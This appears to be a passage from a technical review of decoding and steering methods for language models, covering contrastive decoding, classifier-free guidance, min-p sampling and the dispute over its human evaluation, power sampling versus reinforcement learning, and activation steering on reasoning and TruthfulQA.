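One printed example shows what readers were responding to. Its opening describes a Sonic the Hedgehog video game from 1991. With nucleus sampling, the text drifts from the game to an email header and then to someone's singing career. With contrastive decoding, it stays on the game but calls it a spiritual successor to Sonic 3 & Knuckles, which came out in 1994. Neither question was about accuracy, so this mistake may not have lost the text any votes.

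The comparison also changed both the scoring and the search method. Li and colleagues used beam search to find the text with the best contrastive score, whereas nucleus sampling picks tokens at random. When they sampled from the contrastive scores instead, readers judged the searched version more coherent, by 54 per cent to 42 with GPT-2 XL and 47 to 37 with OPT-13B. Search therefore accounts for some of the advantage. The contrast probably accounts for some too, because the sampled version did as well as the searched one, or nearly as well, on an automatic measure of coherence. But readers never compared contrastive decoding with a lower temperature, or with the plausibility constraint on its own, so the study doesn't show how much the contrast added. Greedy decoding was a weak baseline because it produced endless repetition with both models.

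### Guidance for a chatbot

Sanchez and colleagues tested CFG on GPT4All-J, an open chatbot from 2023. They wrote 25 system prompts, which are standing instructions such as "write a sad response", and 46 user requests, and paired them at random. The chatbot answered each pair twice, once with ordinary sampling and once with CFG at a guidance scale picked at random from 1 to 6. They used the chatbot's default system prompt as the baseline for CFG, rather than no prompt, so CFG amplified the difference that the word "sad" made.

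Seventy-one volunteers cast 611 votes comparing guided and unguided answers, without knowing which was which. They judged which answer better followed the system prompt and which better followed the user's request. At a guidance scale of 3, 75 per cent preferred the guided answer on the system prompt. The split on the user's request was 52 to 48, so the guided answers did no worse there, though they did at scales of 4 and above. If the votes were spread evenly over the six scales, the 75 per cent is based on about 100 votes, with a margin of error of roughly eight points. It is also the best of six results, but the effect is too large to be due to chance.

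However, the volunteers judged how well the answers followed instructions, which CFG is designed to improve, and weren't asked which answer was better overall. In the paper's example of an enthusiastic answer, which is about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the flat unguided version mentions Facebook and the 2016 US presidential election. The printed part of the guided version mentions neither, and describes the affair as "essentially hacking people's brains". The chatbot evidently could write enthusiastically but usually didn't, which is a modest form of latent capability. But a user who wanted to learn about the scandal might have been better off with the unguided answer.

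### The same methods on recent models

Both studies used older models, which looped, drifted and ignored instructions far more than models of 2025 and 2026 do, so methods that correct those faults now have less to correct. Results from 2022 hinted at this, when contrastive decoding's average lead in coherence was 43 points with GPT-2 XL and 35 with the larger OPT-13B. Li and colleagues also found that the method suits summarisation poorly. Even a small summarisation model's most likely output is good, so moving away from it gave worse results than ordinary beam search. A current chatbot answering an ordinary question is probably closer to that case than to GPT-2 XL writing a story, but this is a guess that human raters have not yet tested.

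Evidence about recent models comes mostly from engineers and researchers, with hardly any from readers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, still lists less repetition and better factuality as benefits of contrastive decoding, and includes sensitivity to the choice of small model and doubled computation among its drawbacks. Computation doubles only if the two models are about the same size, and the 2022 study paired OPT-13B with OPT-125M, which has about 1 per cent as many weights. For models that read images, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* reports that tightening the plausibility constraint alone makes sampled answers increasingly similar to greedy ones.

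The 75 per cent figure comes from one chatbot from 2023. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that few developers use CFG when they run large language models, and applies it during training instead. However, *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) combines CFG with a plausibility constraint to make models follow their system prompts, and reports that this works well in practice.

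### Min-p sampling

Min-p sampling is the plausibility constraint from contrastive decoding, used without the contrast, as Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Turning Up the Heat*. It removes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, usually 0.05 or 0.1, and samples from the rest.

Min-p's difference from nucleus sampling matters most at high temperatures. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a model predicts the word after "refraction, reflection and dispersion of" in a sentence about what causes rainbows, and gives "light" a probability of 98.3 per cent. A temperature of 3 cuts this to 34.4 per cent and spreads the remainder over many worse tokens. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 raises it to only 38.2 per cent. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 removes everything except "light" and "sunlight", which get 80.9 and 19.1 per cent. But it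 keeps many tokens after "The battle that ensued", where many continuations would make sense. With min-p, writers should therefore be able to raise the temperature for more variety without getting gibberish.

To test this on people, Nguyen and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, an open Meta model, write creative stories at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. They compared nucleus sampling and min-p in a "low diversity" setting (nucleus threshold 0.1, min-p fraction 0.2) and a "high diversity" setting (0.9 and 0.05). They also included stories from plain sampling, which removes no tokens. Seventy people took part online, and 54 passed the attention checks. Participants all read the same short samples, three at a time, and rated each set from 1 to 10 for quality and for diversity, meaning how different the three felt from one another.

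| Setting | Temperature | Plain: quality / diversity | Nucleus: quality / diversity | Min-p: quality / diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 7.55 / 7.08 | 5.96 / 2.40 | 7.06 / 5.83 |
| Low | 2 | 7.76 / 7.66 | 5.43 / 1.83 | 7.62 / 6.91 |
| Low | 3 | 6.75 / 7.04 | 5.75 / 2.25 | 7.74 / 7.60 |
| High | 1 | 7.96 / 7.66 | 7.67 / 7.04 | 8.02 / 7.74 |
| High | 2 | 7.85 / 7.57 | 7.75 / 7.66 | 7.98 / 7.96 |
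| High | 3 | 6.83 / 7.43 | 7.11 / 7.49 | 7.57 / 7.66 |

Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p scored higher than nucleus sampling in quality and diversity across all settings, and that the difference was statistically significant. ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, ranked the paper among its top submissions and selected it for an oral presentation.

### The re-analysis

In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reexamined the raw scores that Nguyen and colleagues had posted online. They found that Nguyen's paper had left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the total, without saying so. Nguyen and colleagues have since added them. In the low-diversity setting, plain sampling scores higher than min-p on both scales at temperatures 1 and 2.

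Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the high-diversity setting, because min-p is meant to provide quality and diversity together, and Nguyen and colleagues had publicly described the low settings as "quite experimental". Comparing min-p with both rivals, at three temperatures and on two scales, took twelve tests. Each was a one-sided paired t-test, which checks whether the same people tended to score min-p higher. Min-p was significantly ahead in five of the twelve at the usual 5 per cent level. Because running more tests makes a significant result by chance more likely, Schaeffer and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. Only one lead remained significant, in quality over plain sampling at temperature 3. For min-p to be consistently better, all twelve leads would have to be real, but the weakest had a p-value of 0.378, so a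 lead at least that large would appear 38 per cent of the time if there were no real difference. They concluded that min-p was indistinguishable from the other methods in almost all settings.

Nguyen and colleagues had reached a different answer by pooling all the settings into one t-test, which checks whether min-p is better on average. That average depends heavily on the badly chosen threshold of 0.1 for nucleus sampling in the low setting. At this threshold, nucleus sampling keeps only the top token whenever that token has at least a tenth of the probability, which is most of the time. This is close to greedy decoding, so the three stories come out much alike and get diversity scores of around 2. Min-p leads nucleus sampling by 1.8 points across the whole table, but the lead is 3.2 points in the low setting and 0.4 in the high one, so most of it comes from the weak baseline.

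The raters' written comments don't support the claim either. By Schaeffer and colleagues' count, more raters named plain sampling as their favourite than named min-p, and min-p was only slightly ahead of nucleus sampling.

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, and min-p's higher average in all twelve comparisons could reflect a small real advantage. But the same min-p stories appear in several of the comparisons, so the twelve results are not independent. The t-tests on both sides of the dispute also treat the raters as the sample, although each condition contains only three stories. Ratings from fifty-four people can establish that they prefer those three stories, but not that min-p produces better stories in general. Plain sampling gives an idea of how much this limitation matters, because it has no threshold to set and its low and high rows are therefore the same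 method rated twice. At temperature 1, those two rows differ by 0.41 in quality and 0.58 in diversity, and nine of min-p's twelve leads are smaller than 0.41.

### Unequal tuning

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that, in a creative writing test scored by a judge model, Nguyen and colleagues had tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for nucleus sampling, and about ten times as many as for plain sampling. This gave min-p an advantage, because the best of many noisy scores is usually higher than the best of a few, even if the methods are equally good. Min-p's best result, a win rate of 56.5 per cent against plain sampling at temperature 1, fell to 52.9 per cent when the same setting ran with a different random seed.

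To make the comparison fair, Schaeffer and colleagues ran the methods on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with temperatures from 0 to 3 and six thresholds for each rule, and compared the best score each method reached after the same number of tries. In a blog post also called *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of method made little difference for 15 of the 18 models, and that nucleus sampling did better for the other three. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompts were in a format meant only for Llama models. A rerun with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p did better on two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

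### The reply and the second study

Nguyen and colleagues answered the criticism with a new human study. They blamed the small differences in the old one on their software, which had applied the temperature after removing tokens. In the rainbow example, both methods would then have removed every token except "light" before the temperature had any effect, so they would have behaved identically. For the new study, they used software that applied the temperature first, and changed the nucleus thresholds to 0.9 and 0.95 and the min-p fractions to 0.1 and 0.05.

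The new study also changed the raters' task. In the original study, raters had 25 to 30 minutes for 54 samples, about half a minute each, and the rush affected their ratings. One passage from plain sampling at temperature 3, which included the words "water cascader down massive cavern", received 7 or 8 out of 10. The new study gave raters more time, one full story per condition instead of three short samples, and instructions to mark down incoherent writing.

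At temperature 1 the methods were again close, with average quality between 6.7 and 7.6 for all of them. They differed much more at higher temperatures. At temperature 2, with the looser thresholds, min-p scored 6.03 for quality and nucleus sampling scored 1.37. At temperature 3, with the stricter thresholds, they scored 5.80 and 1.23. The order of operations can't fully explain the change from the original study. Plain sampling removes no tokens, so the order doesn't affect it, yet its quality at temperature 3 fell from about 6.8 to 1.0. The longer stories, the new instructions or some other difference between the two programs must also have contributed.

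Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p may help at high temperatures, but point out that it leads by a wide margin only at temperatures high enough to lower its own scores. Someone who wants a good story can leave the temperature at 1 and use any of the three methods. The only result that would justify a higher temperature is min-p's diversity score of 7.80 at temperature 2, the highest in the study, but Schaeffer and colleagues say that the posted data give 5.80. If they are right, min-p's best diversity score is 7.10 at temperature 2, barely above its 6.97 at temperature 1, so raising the temperature adds almost no variety.

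Other researchers' results are consistent with this. *Top-H Decoding* (2025), which proposes a competing rule, had 14 PhD students rate stories from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for creativity and coherence. At temperature 1, nucleus sampling and min-p were within 0.15 points of each other on both scales. At temperature 2, min-p was 2.4 points ahead on creativity and one point behind on coherence. In the published scores, coherence rises with temperature and creativity falls, the reverse of what one would expect, so the two headings may be swapped. If so, min-p's large lead was in coherence, as Nguyen and colleagues would predict. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) had people compare its new rule with another recent one, Top-nσ. They preferred the new rule in 75 of 200 cases and Top-nσ in 67, a gap of a size that luck alone would produce about half the time.

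### What readers can't see

Readers notice steering when the unsteered text has a visible fault, such as a change of subject, an ignored instruction or a string of nonsense. When sensible methods all produce readable text, readers' preferences are weak and hard to separate from chance differences in which stories they read.

Someone who reads one text per prompt can't tell whether a decoding method has reduced variety. Contrastive decoding with beam search always gives the same continuation for the same opening, while nucleus sampling gives a new one each time. Li and colleagues' readers saw one continuation from each method, so this difference could not affect their votes. CFG made the next token more predictable on average, but Sanchez and colleagues' volunteers also saw only one guided answer at a time. In the original min-p study, however, raters saw three samples together. Lowering the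 nucleus threshold from 0.9 to 0.1 at temperature 1 cut the diversity score from 7.04 to 2.40, but quality only from 7.67 to 5.96. In the second study, raters saw one story per condition, so their diversity scores can't have measured how much stories differ from one another.

A preference for fluent, focused text also doesn't show that steering has made a model more capable. Li and colleagues report that GPT-2 XL with contrastive decoding scored 0.69 on their automatic measure of how closely a continuation matches its opening, while GPT-3 Davinci with sampling scored 0.57. Yet GPT-3 Davinci has more than a hundred times as many weights and answers factual questions on almost any subject far more accurately.

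## Decoding experiments with checkable answers

Readers can prefer a fluent, focused text even when it is wrong. A script that checks answers ignores fluency, so a gain on tasks with checkable answers largely rules out evaluator bias. Scripts can still mark correct answers wrong. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reviewed 100 answers per method that had been marked wrong using the answer key for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and found that about half were correct. A script also has to find an answer before it can mark it, so a model that uses the expected format more often will score higher without reasoning any better.

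Even with an answer key, the experimenter has to run the unsteered model greedily or at a low temperature. Stray tokens at temperature 1 can ruin a calculation as easily as a story, and so weaken the baseline.

### Contrastive decoding on reasoning tests

O'Brien and Lewis compared contrastive decoding with greedy decoding, so a badly chosen temperature can't explain their gains. They paired LLaMA-65B, an open Meta model from 2023, with a model of the same design that had 1.5 billion weights. They set the contrast strength, a in the shared formula, to 0.5 and used the same plausibility cutoff as Li and colleagues, one tenth. Eight worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to write out its reasoning before answering.

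On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, contrastive decoding raised LLaMA-65B's score from 51.0 to 56.8 per cent. At a strength of 0.25 the score reached 57.7, slightly above GPT-3.5's 57.1, but at a strength of 1 it fell to 44.6. HellaSwag tests common sense by asking which of several endings best continues a passage. The model writes no text for this test, because a program scores each ending and picks the highest. Using contrastive scores instead of ordinary probabilities raised accuracy from 84.2 to 88.0 per cent.

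The method did not help on every task. It lowered accuracy on two tests of factual recall, from 72.2 to 69.9 on TriviaQA and from 60.0 to 57.8 on OpenBookQA. Smaller LLaMA models mostly did worse with it on commonsense questions. On MATH, which is much harder than GSM8K, LLaMA-65B solved about 10 per cent of problems with or without the contrast. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the contrast amplifies what the large model has learned better than the small one, so it has nothing to amplify when problems are far too hard for both.

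When the errors on 100 GSM8K questions were sorted by hand, contrastive decoding had reduced misunderstandings of the question from 24 to 21 and missing steps from 22 to 20, but arithmetic errors had risen from 4 to 8. The total fell only from 54 to 52, so this is weak evidence that the method specifically prevents abstract reasoning errors. There is better evidence that it reduces copying. Across 26,000 sampled answers, contrastive decoding repeated fewer words from the question, and the share of correct answers rose from 44.6 to 51.1 per cent. The answers were about as long as before, and about 95 per cent were in a readable format with either method, so neither longer working nor tidier formatting explains the rise.

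The plausibility constraint doesn't explain all the gains either, although it seems to explain those in models that take images as input. O'Brien and Lewis sampled 20 answers to each GSM8K question and took the most common one. Using the constraint and the contrast together raised the majority-vote score from 68.0 to 74.0, but the constraint alone didn't help when the vote included many answers.

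The contrast improves scores only if the second model makes the right kind of errors. LLaMA-65B's GSM8K score fell slightly, to 49.9, when the second model was a fully trained 7-billion-parameter model, presumably because that model was right too often. The score rose to 57.0 when the second model was the same 7-billion-parameter model taken a tenth of the way through its training.

### Guidance on benchmarks

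LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The passages are chosen so that people can guess the word from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. Sanchez and colleagues used CFG at a guidance scale of 1.5 to raise LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 73.6 to 81.3 per cent, above the 77.9 per cent scored by PaLM-540B, a Google model with almost eighty times as many weights. For the prediction without the prompt, they kept only the last token of the passage. Guidance therefore penalised words that tend to follow that token and favoured words that the rest of the passage made more likely, which is the use of context that LAMBADA tests. Because each answer is only one word, small risks of error could not add up over many tokens as they do in long answers.

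The gain did not carry over to every test. All 15 models scored lower with CFG on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about which of two things a sentence refers to, and Sanchez and colleagues could not explain the drop. The four LLaMA models also scored lower with CFG on TriviaQA, and LLaMA-65B scored lower on that test with contrastive decoding.

Formatting explains some of CFG's gains on longer answers. On GSM8K, mild guidance made two chatbots more likely to end with an answer that the scoring script could read, and accuracy rose too. With stronger guidance, the answers stayed readable but accuracy fell. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, guidance seems to have reduced the diversity of outputs. With a guidance scale of 1.1 and a temperature of 0.2, the small model CodeGen-350M improved its pass@1 from 11.0 to 11.8 per cent, but its pass@100 fell from 22.0 to 20.1 per cent. It stopped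 solving many problems that it had occasionally solved without guidance.

Guidance can also make the results worse on some prompts even when it raises the average score. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, studied this in LLaDA-Instruct, an open masked diffusion language model, which starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps instead of writing left to right. They gave it 13 kinds of task with automatic checks, such as including certain keywords or avoiding commas, with 200 prompts of each kind. At a guidance scale of 3, every kind included some prompts that succeeded without guidance, some that needed it, some that it harmed and some that failed either way.

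They then turned guidance off partway through. When each prompt had its own switching point, success fell by no more than 2.4 percentage points on any kind of task compared with guidance throughout. On tasks that required a particular sentiment, it rose from 66.6 to 70.8 per cent. At the median switching point for the keyword, length and sentiment tasks, between 55 and 78 per cent of the text was still blank. These averages somewhat overstate how well the rule works, because some prompts had no safe switching point among those tested and kept guidance to the end. Still, for many prompts guidance seems to matter mainly in the early choices, after which the model can satisfy the constraint without help.

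### How power sampling works

Karan and Du's power sampling aims at the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole text to a power α and rescales. They used α = 4. Their program builds an answer like this:

1. Generate a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/α, or 0.25.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far, keep everything before it, and generate a new ending of the same length at the same temperature.
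3. Compute the ratio R below. Replace the old version with the new one if R is at least 1, and otherwise do so with probability R.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the text has had ten revisions.
5. Add another block and revise again, with cuts allowed anywhere in the text, until the model ends its answer or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The ratio is

R = (p(new) / p(old))<sup>α</sup> × q(old) / q(new)

where p is the model's ordinary probability for a version and q is the probability that sampling at temperature 0.25 would produce its ending. The first part favours more probable text. The second part corrects for the fact that low-temperature sampling already proposes such text more often. Suppose the new version is twice as probable as the old one, so the first part is 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16. If low-temperature sampling is also 20 times as likely to produce the new ending, R is 0.8, and the program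 accepts the new version 80 per cent of the time.

With these settings, much of the ratio cancels out. Each token of an ending then contributes the sum of the fourth powers of all the next-token probabilities at that position. This sum is large when one token has most of the probability. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.656, and if they have 0.5 each, it is 0.125. R is the product of these sums along the new ending divided by the product along the old one, so the program favours working in which one token had most of the probability at most positions. *Sharpen Without Search* (Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for a related sampler.

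The program never uses an answer key. It needs more computing than ordinary sampling because it generates almost nine times as many tokens for a MATH500 answer of average length.

### Power sampling against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that rewards a model for correct answers. Their GRPO models had trained on math problems from the same collection as MATH500. GPQA is a set of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a single try.

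| Model | Test | Temperature 1 | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
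| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

On MATH500, the two Qwen models came within four points of their GRPO versions. One problem was to find the remainder when a large negative number is divided by 18. Qwen2.5-Math-7B with power sampling did the division and got the correct answer, 13. The GRPO version used a false shortcut, adding up the digits, and got 4.

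Power sampling's lead over GRPO on code is less impressive than it looks, because the GRPO models were trained only on math. The largest lead, 59.8 points with Phi-3.5-mini, is partly due to GRPO training lowering the share of programming tasks that model solved from 21.3 to 13.4 per cent.

Power sampling also did well when Qwen2.5-Math-7B had many tries per problem. Its pass@k on MATH500 stayed above that of ordinary sampling until the two curves met at large k, while the GRPO-trained version levelled off lower. We would expect this pattern if the capability were already latent in the base model. Karan and Du conclude that base models' abilities are "underutilized at sampling time".

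### The October 2026 critique

Talwar and colleagues agree that power samplers raise scores but dispute the explanation. When they ran Karan and Du's method for 400 revisions, it behaved more like a hill climber as α grew, accepting almost only more probable versions and then getting stuck.

Power-SMC, a faster variant from 2026, has a different problem. It extends 64 candidate answers in parallel, gives each a weight, and occasionally replaces low-weight candidates with copies of high-weight ones. Talwar and colleagues found that within 64 tokens of each replacement, about eight candidates held nearly all the weight. By the end of one run, the 64 candidates descended from only six openings. Changing α barely affected the probability of the final answers, whereas a sampler that reached the power distribution would produce more probable answers as α rose.

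If the samplers succeed only because they keep probable text, a cruder method that also keeps probable text should do as well. Talwar and colleagues generated 16 answers in parallel at low temperature. After every 64 tokens, they kept the four most probable answers and copied them to make 16 again. These are the results for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
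| Temperature 1 | 39.0 | 28.6 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 31.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 |
| Best-of-N, average probability per token | 67.2 | 32.2 |
| Best-of-N, total probability | 62.6 | 32.2 |
| Best-of-N with regular copying | 70.0 | 29.7 |

On MATH500, the crude method came within 0.6 points of Power-SMC. The two ordinary best-of-N methods, which choose only among finished answers, scored lower, so dropping weak attempts early seems to help. The gaps nearly disappear on GPQA. That test has 198 questions, so the half-point difference between low temperature and Power-SMC is about one question.

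Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu partly defend the more careful samplers. Their sampler is the same as Karan and Du's, except that it tends to cut the text where the model's uncertainty has just jumped, for example where a proof could take several routes. With the same number of tokens, it scored higher than ordinary best-of-N at low temperature in five of six comparisons. But they did not test it against best-of-N with regular copying, so the two sets of results are compatible.

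Talwar and colleagues also tested whether getting closer to the power distribution improves answers, and found that it depended on the model. They trained a small add-on for each model to match the distribution directly, using the model's own probabilities and no correct answers. With the base model, this training led to the overly short answers described earlier. The Instruct version, which has further training as a chatbot, kept its answers to a sensible length. At α = 4, it scored 78.4 on MATH500 and 41.0 on GPQA, compared with 75.4 and 35.1 at low temperature without the add-on. Phi-3.5-mini scored lower on MATH500 with the add-on (43.6) than with Power-SMC (46.6).

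Their most interesting result for latent capability comes from giving the model many attempts at each problem. Strong sharpening lowered the Instruct model's pass@k on MATH500, as expected if it narrows the range of answers. But mild sharpening (α = 1.5) raised pass@k at large k above that of the unsharpened model, which a method that only narrowed the range could not do. Talwar and colleagues conclude that mild sharpening brings out reasoning that the model can do but rarely samples at temperature 1. A simpler explanation may be that mild sharpening makes it less likely that one stray token will spoil an attempt heading for the right answer. If so, a temperature of 0.67 without the add-on might achieve much the same.

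### Training the sharpening into the model

Potraghloo and colleagues, several of whom developed Power-SMC, trained a model to give sharpened answers without a sampler. The model writes 16 candidate answers to a math question at low temperature, and a frozen copy of the original model weights them according to the power distribution. Training then makes the heavily weighted answers more likely. This isn't steering, because it changes the model's parameters, but it doesn't use an answer key. Any improvement must therefore come from the questions and the information already in the model's own probabilities.

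They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 200 of the MATH500 problems, with four answers to each.

| Sampling | Pass@1, before training | Pass@1, after | Pass@4, before | Pass@4, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 50.3 | 73.3 | 82.0 | 88.5 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 70.1 | 78.5 | 85.0 | 86.0 |

Training appears to add 23.0 points at temperature 1 but only 8.4 at temperature 0.25. Lowering the untrained model's temperature adds 19.9 points, about 86 per cent as much as training adds at temperature 1. The 8.4-point gain is unlikely to be luck, because it is almost three times the standard error and two further training runs did slightly better.

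The trained model seems to have learned to do what the sampler did. On 250 problems, a sampler with 16 candidates raised the original model's score from 66.8 to 79.2 per cent. The trained model scored 78.4 per cent with a single answer, and using the sampler on it added only 1.6 points.

Potraghloo and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves under many kinds of training signal, including rewards unrelated to whether its answers are right. Its gains therefore warrant particular caution, and their results on other models matter more. For deepseek-math-7b-rl, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning on math, lowering the temperature added nothing on MATH500, but their training added 4.4 points. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.9 to 7.9, so the size of that gain is very uncertain.

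### How much the temperature-1 baseline explains

Three teams have tested power sampling with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, and all of them report a low-temperature score. Each gain can therefore be split into the part due to lower temperature alone and the part the sampler adds.

| Test | Temperature 1 | Low temperature | Sampler | Total gain | From temperature | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
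| Karan and Du | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 20.8 | 13.0 (63%) | 7.8 |
| Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, with Karan and Du's sampler | 35.9 | 62.3 | 67.4 | 31.5 | 26.4 (84%) | 5.1 |
| Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, with their own sampler | 35.9 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 36.0 | 26.4 (73%) | 9.6 |
| Talwar and colleagues, Power-SMC | 39.0 | 63.1 | 70.6 | 31.6 | 24.1 (76%) | 7.5 |
| Talwar and colleagues, best-of-N with copying | 39.0 | 63.1 | 70.0 | 31.0 | 24.1 (78%) | 6.9 |

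Between 63 and 84 per cent of the gain comes from no longer sampling at temperature 1. What remains is five to ten points.

The low-temperature scores agree to within a point, but those at temperature 1 differ by 14 points. Karan and Du's 49.8 for Qwen2.5-7B is the outlier. It may be a mistake, because their table gives Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B identical temperature-1 scores on HumanEval and GPQA and almost identical ones on MATH500. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu got 50.1 for the Math model, close to Karan and Du's figure, but only 35.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. If the true score for Qwen2.5-7B is below 40, lower temperature explains roughly three quarters of Karan and Du's gain as well.

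Lowering the temperature matters even more for code. In Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu's tests, it accounts for 31.3 of the 35.9 points that Qwen2.5-7B gained on HumanEval. The gain beyond lowering the temperature is also smaller with other models. Their sampler added 2.9 points to the low-temperature MATH500 score of the newer Qwen3-8B-Base, a small but statistically clear gain. In Talwar and colleagues' tests on the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B, lowering the temperature added only 2.3 points and Power-SMC added another 1.5. Chatbot training may already have done much of the sharpening, though this model also had less room to improve because it started at 73 per cent.

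The gain from lowering the temperature reflects capability the model already has, but anyone who uses a low temperature or greedy decoding already gets that gain. Karan and Du's claim that base models are underused holds strongly for sampling at temperature 1 but only modestly at 0.25.

The remainder is also latent capability, since no answer key guided the samplers, but each of these methods uses many times as much computing as the single low-temperature answer in the comparison. Extra computing can help a lot even when used simply. For example, a majority vote over 20 answers raised LLaMA-65B's score on GSM8K from 51.0 to 68.0.

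The samplers probably choose better among answers that the model already gives quite often. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 70.1 per cent of Potraghloo and colleagues' problems in one low-temperature try and 85.0 per cent in at least one of four tries. A program that could always recognise a right answer among the four would therefore score 85.0 per cent. The 16-candidate sampler scored well below that, at 79.2 per cent, though on a slightly different set of problems. On GPQA, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scores about 29 per cent at temperature 1, and guessing scores about 25 per cent, so the samplers had little existing ability to bring out.

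## Activation steering experiments with checkable answers

Unlike power sampling, activation steering changes the computation that produces the probabilities, so in principle it could bring out answers that ordinary sampling almost never produces. An answer key shows whether steered answers are right more often, but not why. Steering may let the model use knowledge that its usual answers don't reflect. It may only improve the format, for example by making the model write out its working or give a plain "yes" that a script can read. Or the model may already be able to do every step of the reasoning, and steering helps it choose when to do each one, such as when to check a result and when to stop checking.

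### Building and applying a steering vector

Small reasoning models often recheck their work so many times that they waste much of their answer. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a vector to suppress this habit in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. The basic recipe is:

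1. Have the model solve 100 training problems, and split each solution into paragraphs. Sort them into reflective paragraphs, which contain words such as "wait" or "verify", and ordinary ones.
2. Record the activations at the first token of each paragraph, at layer 20 of 28.
3. For each problem, subtract the average for ordinary paragraphs from the average for reflective ones. Average these differences over all problems and scale the result to length 1. This is the steering vector v.
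4. Choose a coefficient α on held-out problems. Here it was −100, and the minus sign pushes the model away from reflection.
5. While the model works on a new problem, replace the activations h with h + αv at the points where a new paragraph begins.

Suppose each token had two activations instead of 1,536, and no scaling were applied. If reflective paragraphs average (3, 1) and ordinary ones (1, 2), the vector is the difference, (2, −1). A token with activations (2, 1.5) is halfway between the averages, and a coefficient of −0.5 moves it to (1, 2), the ordinary average.

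The effect of steering depends heavily on which examples are used to build the vector. Zhuang and colleagues took 541 paragraphs that the keywords had picked out and had the model continue ten times from the start of each. The behaviour appeared again in at least eight of the ten continuations for only 36 paragraphs, so most of the original examples were accidents of wording. With answers limited to 1,024 tokens, a vector built from those 36 alone raised accuracy on MATH500 to 49.6 per cent, compared with 42.6 per cent for a vector built from all 541.

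### Truthfulness in 2023

The best-known early results come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit misconceptions from people and from models trained on human writing. In the multiple-choice version, a program computes the model's probability for each listed answer and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. In the other version, the model writes its own answer, and two judge models decide whether it is true and whether it is informative.

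Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish true answers from false ones using only that head's activations. They then took the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and, at every token the model wrote, shifted each head's activations in the direction from the average for false answers to the average for true ones. The table gives their results in per cent, with greedy decoding for the written answers. The "informative" column is the combined score divided by the score for truth.

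| Model | True | Informative | True and informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 | 97 | 30.5 | 25.7 |
| LLaMA-7B, steered | 49.1 | 89 | 43.5 | 25.9 |
| LLaMA-7B, examples in the prompt | 49.5 | 100 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, examples and steering | 53.5 | 96 | 51.4 | 32.5 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 | 99 | 32.5 | 27.8 |
| Alpaca, steered | 66.6 | 98 | 65.1 | 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 | 93 | 51.5 | 33.3 |
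| Vicuna, steered | 88.6 | 84 | 74.0 | 38.9 |

Alpaca and Vicuna are chatbots made from LLaMA-7B. Their vectors were built from half of the questions and tested on the other half. The LLaMA-7B rows use only 5 per cent of the questions to build the vector or fill the prompt.

Some of the gain in truthfulness comes from caution. A model that always replied "I have no comment" would never say anything false, and LLaMA-7B gave that reply more often as the steering got stronger. Its combined score for truthfulness and informativeness therefore rose at first and then fell. Vicuna also became less informative. But Alpaca's truthfulness score doubled while it stayed almost as informative as before, so evasion can't explain that result.

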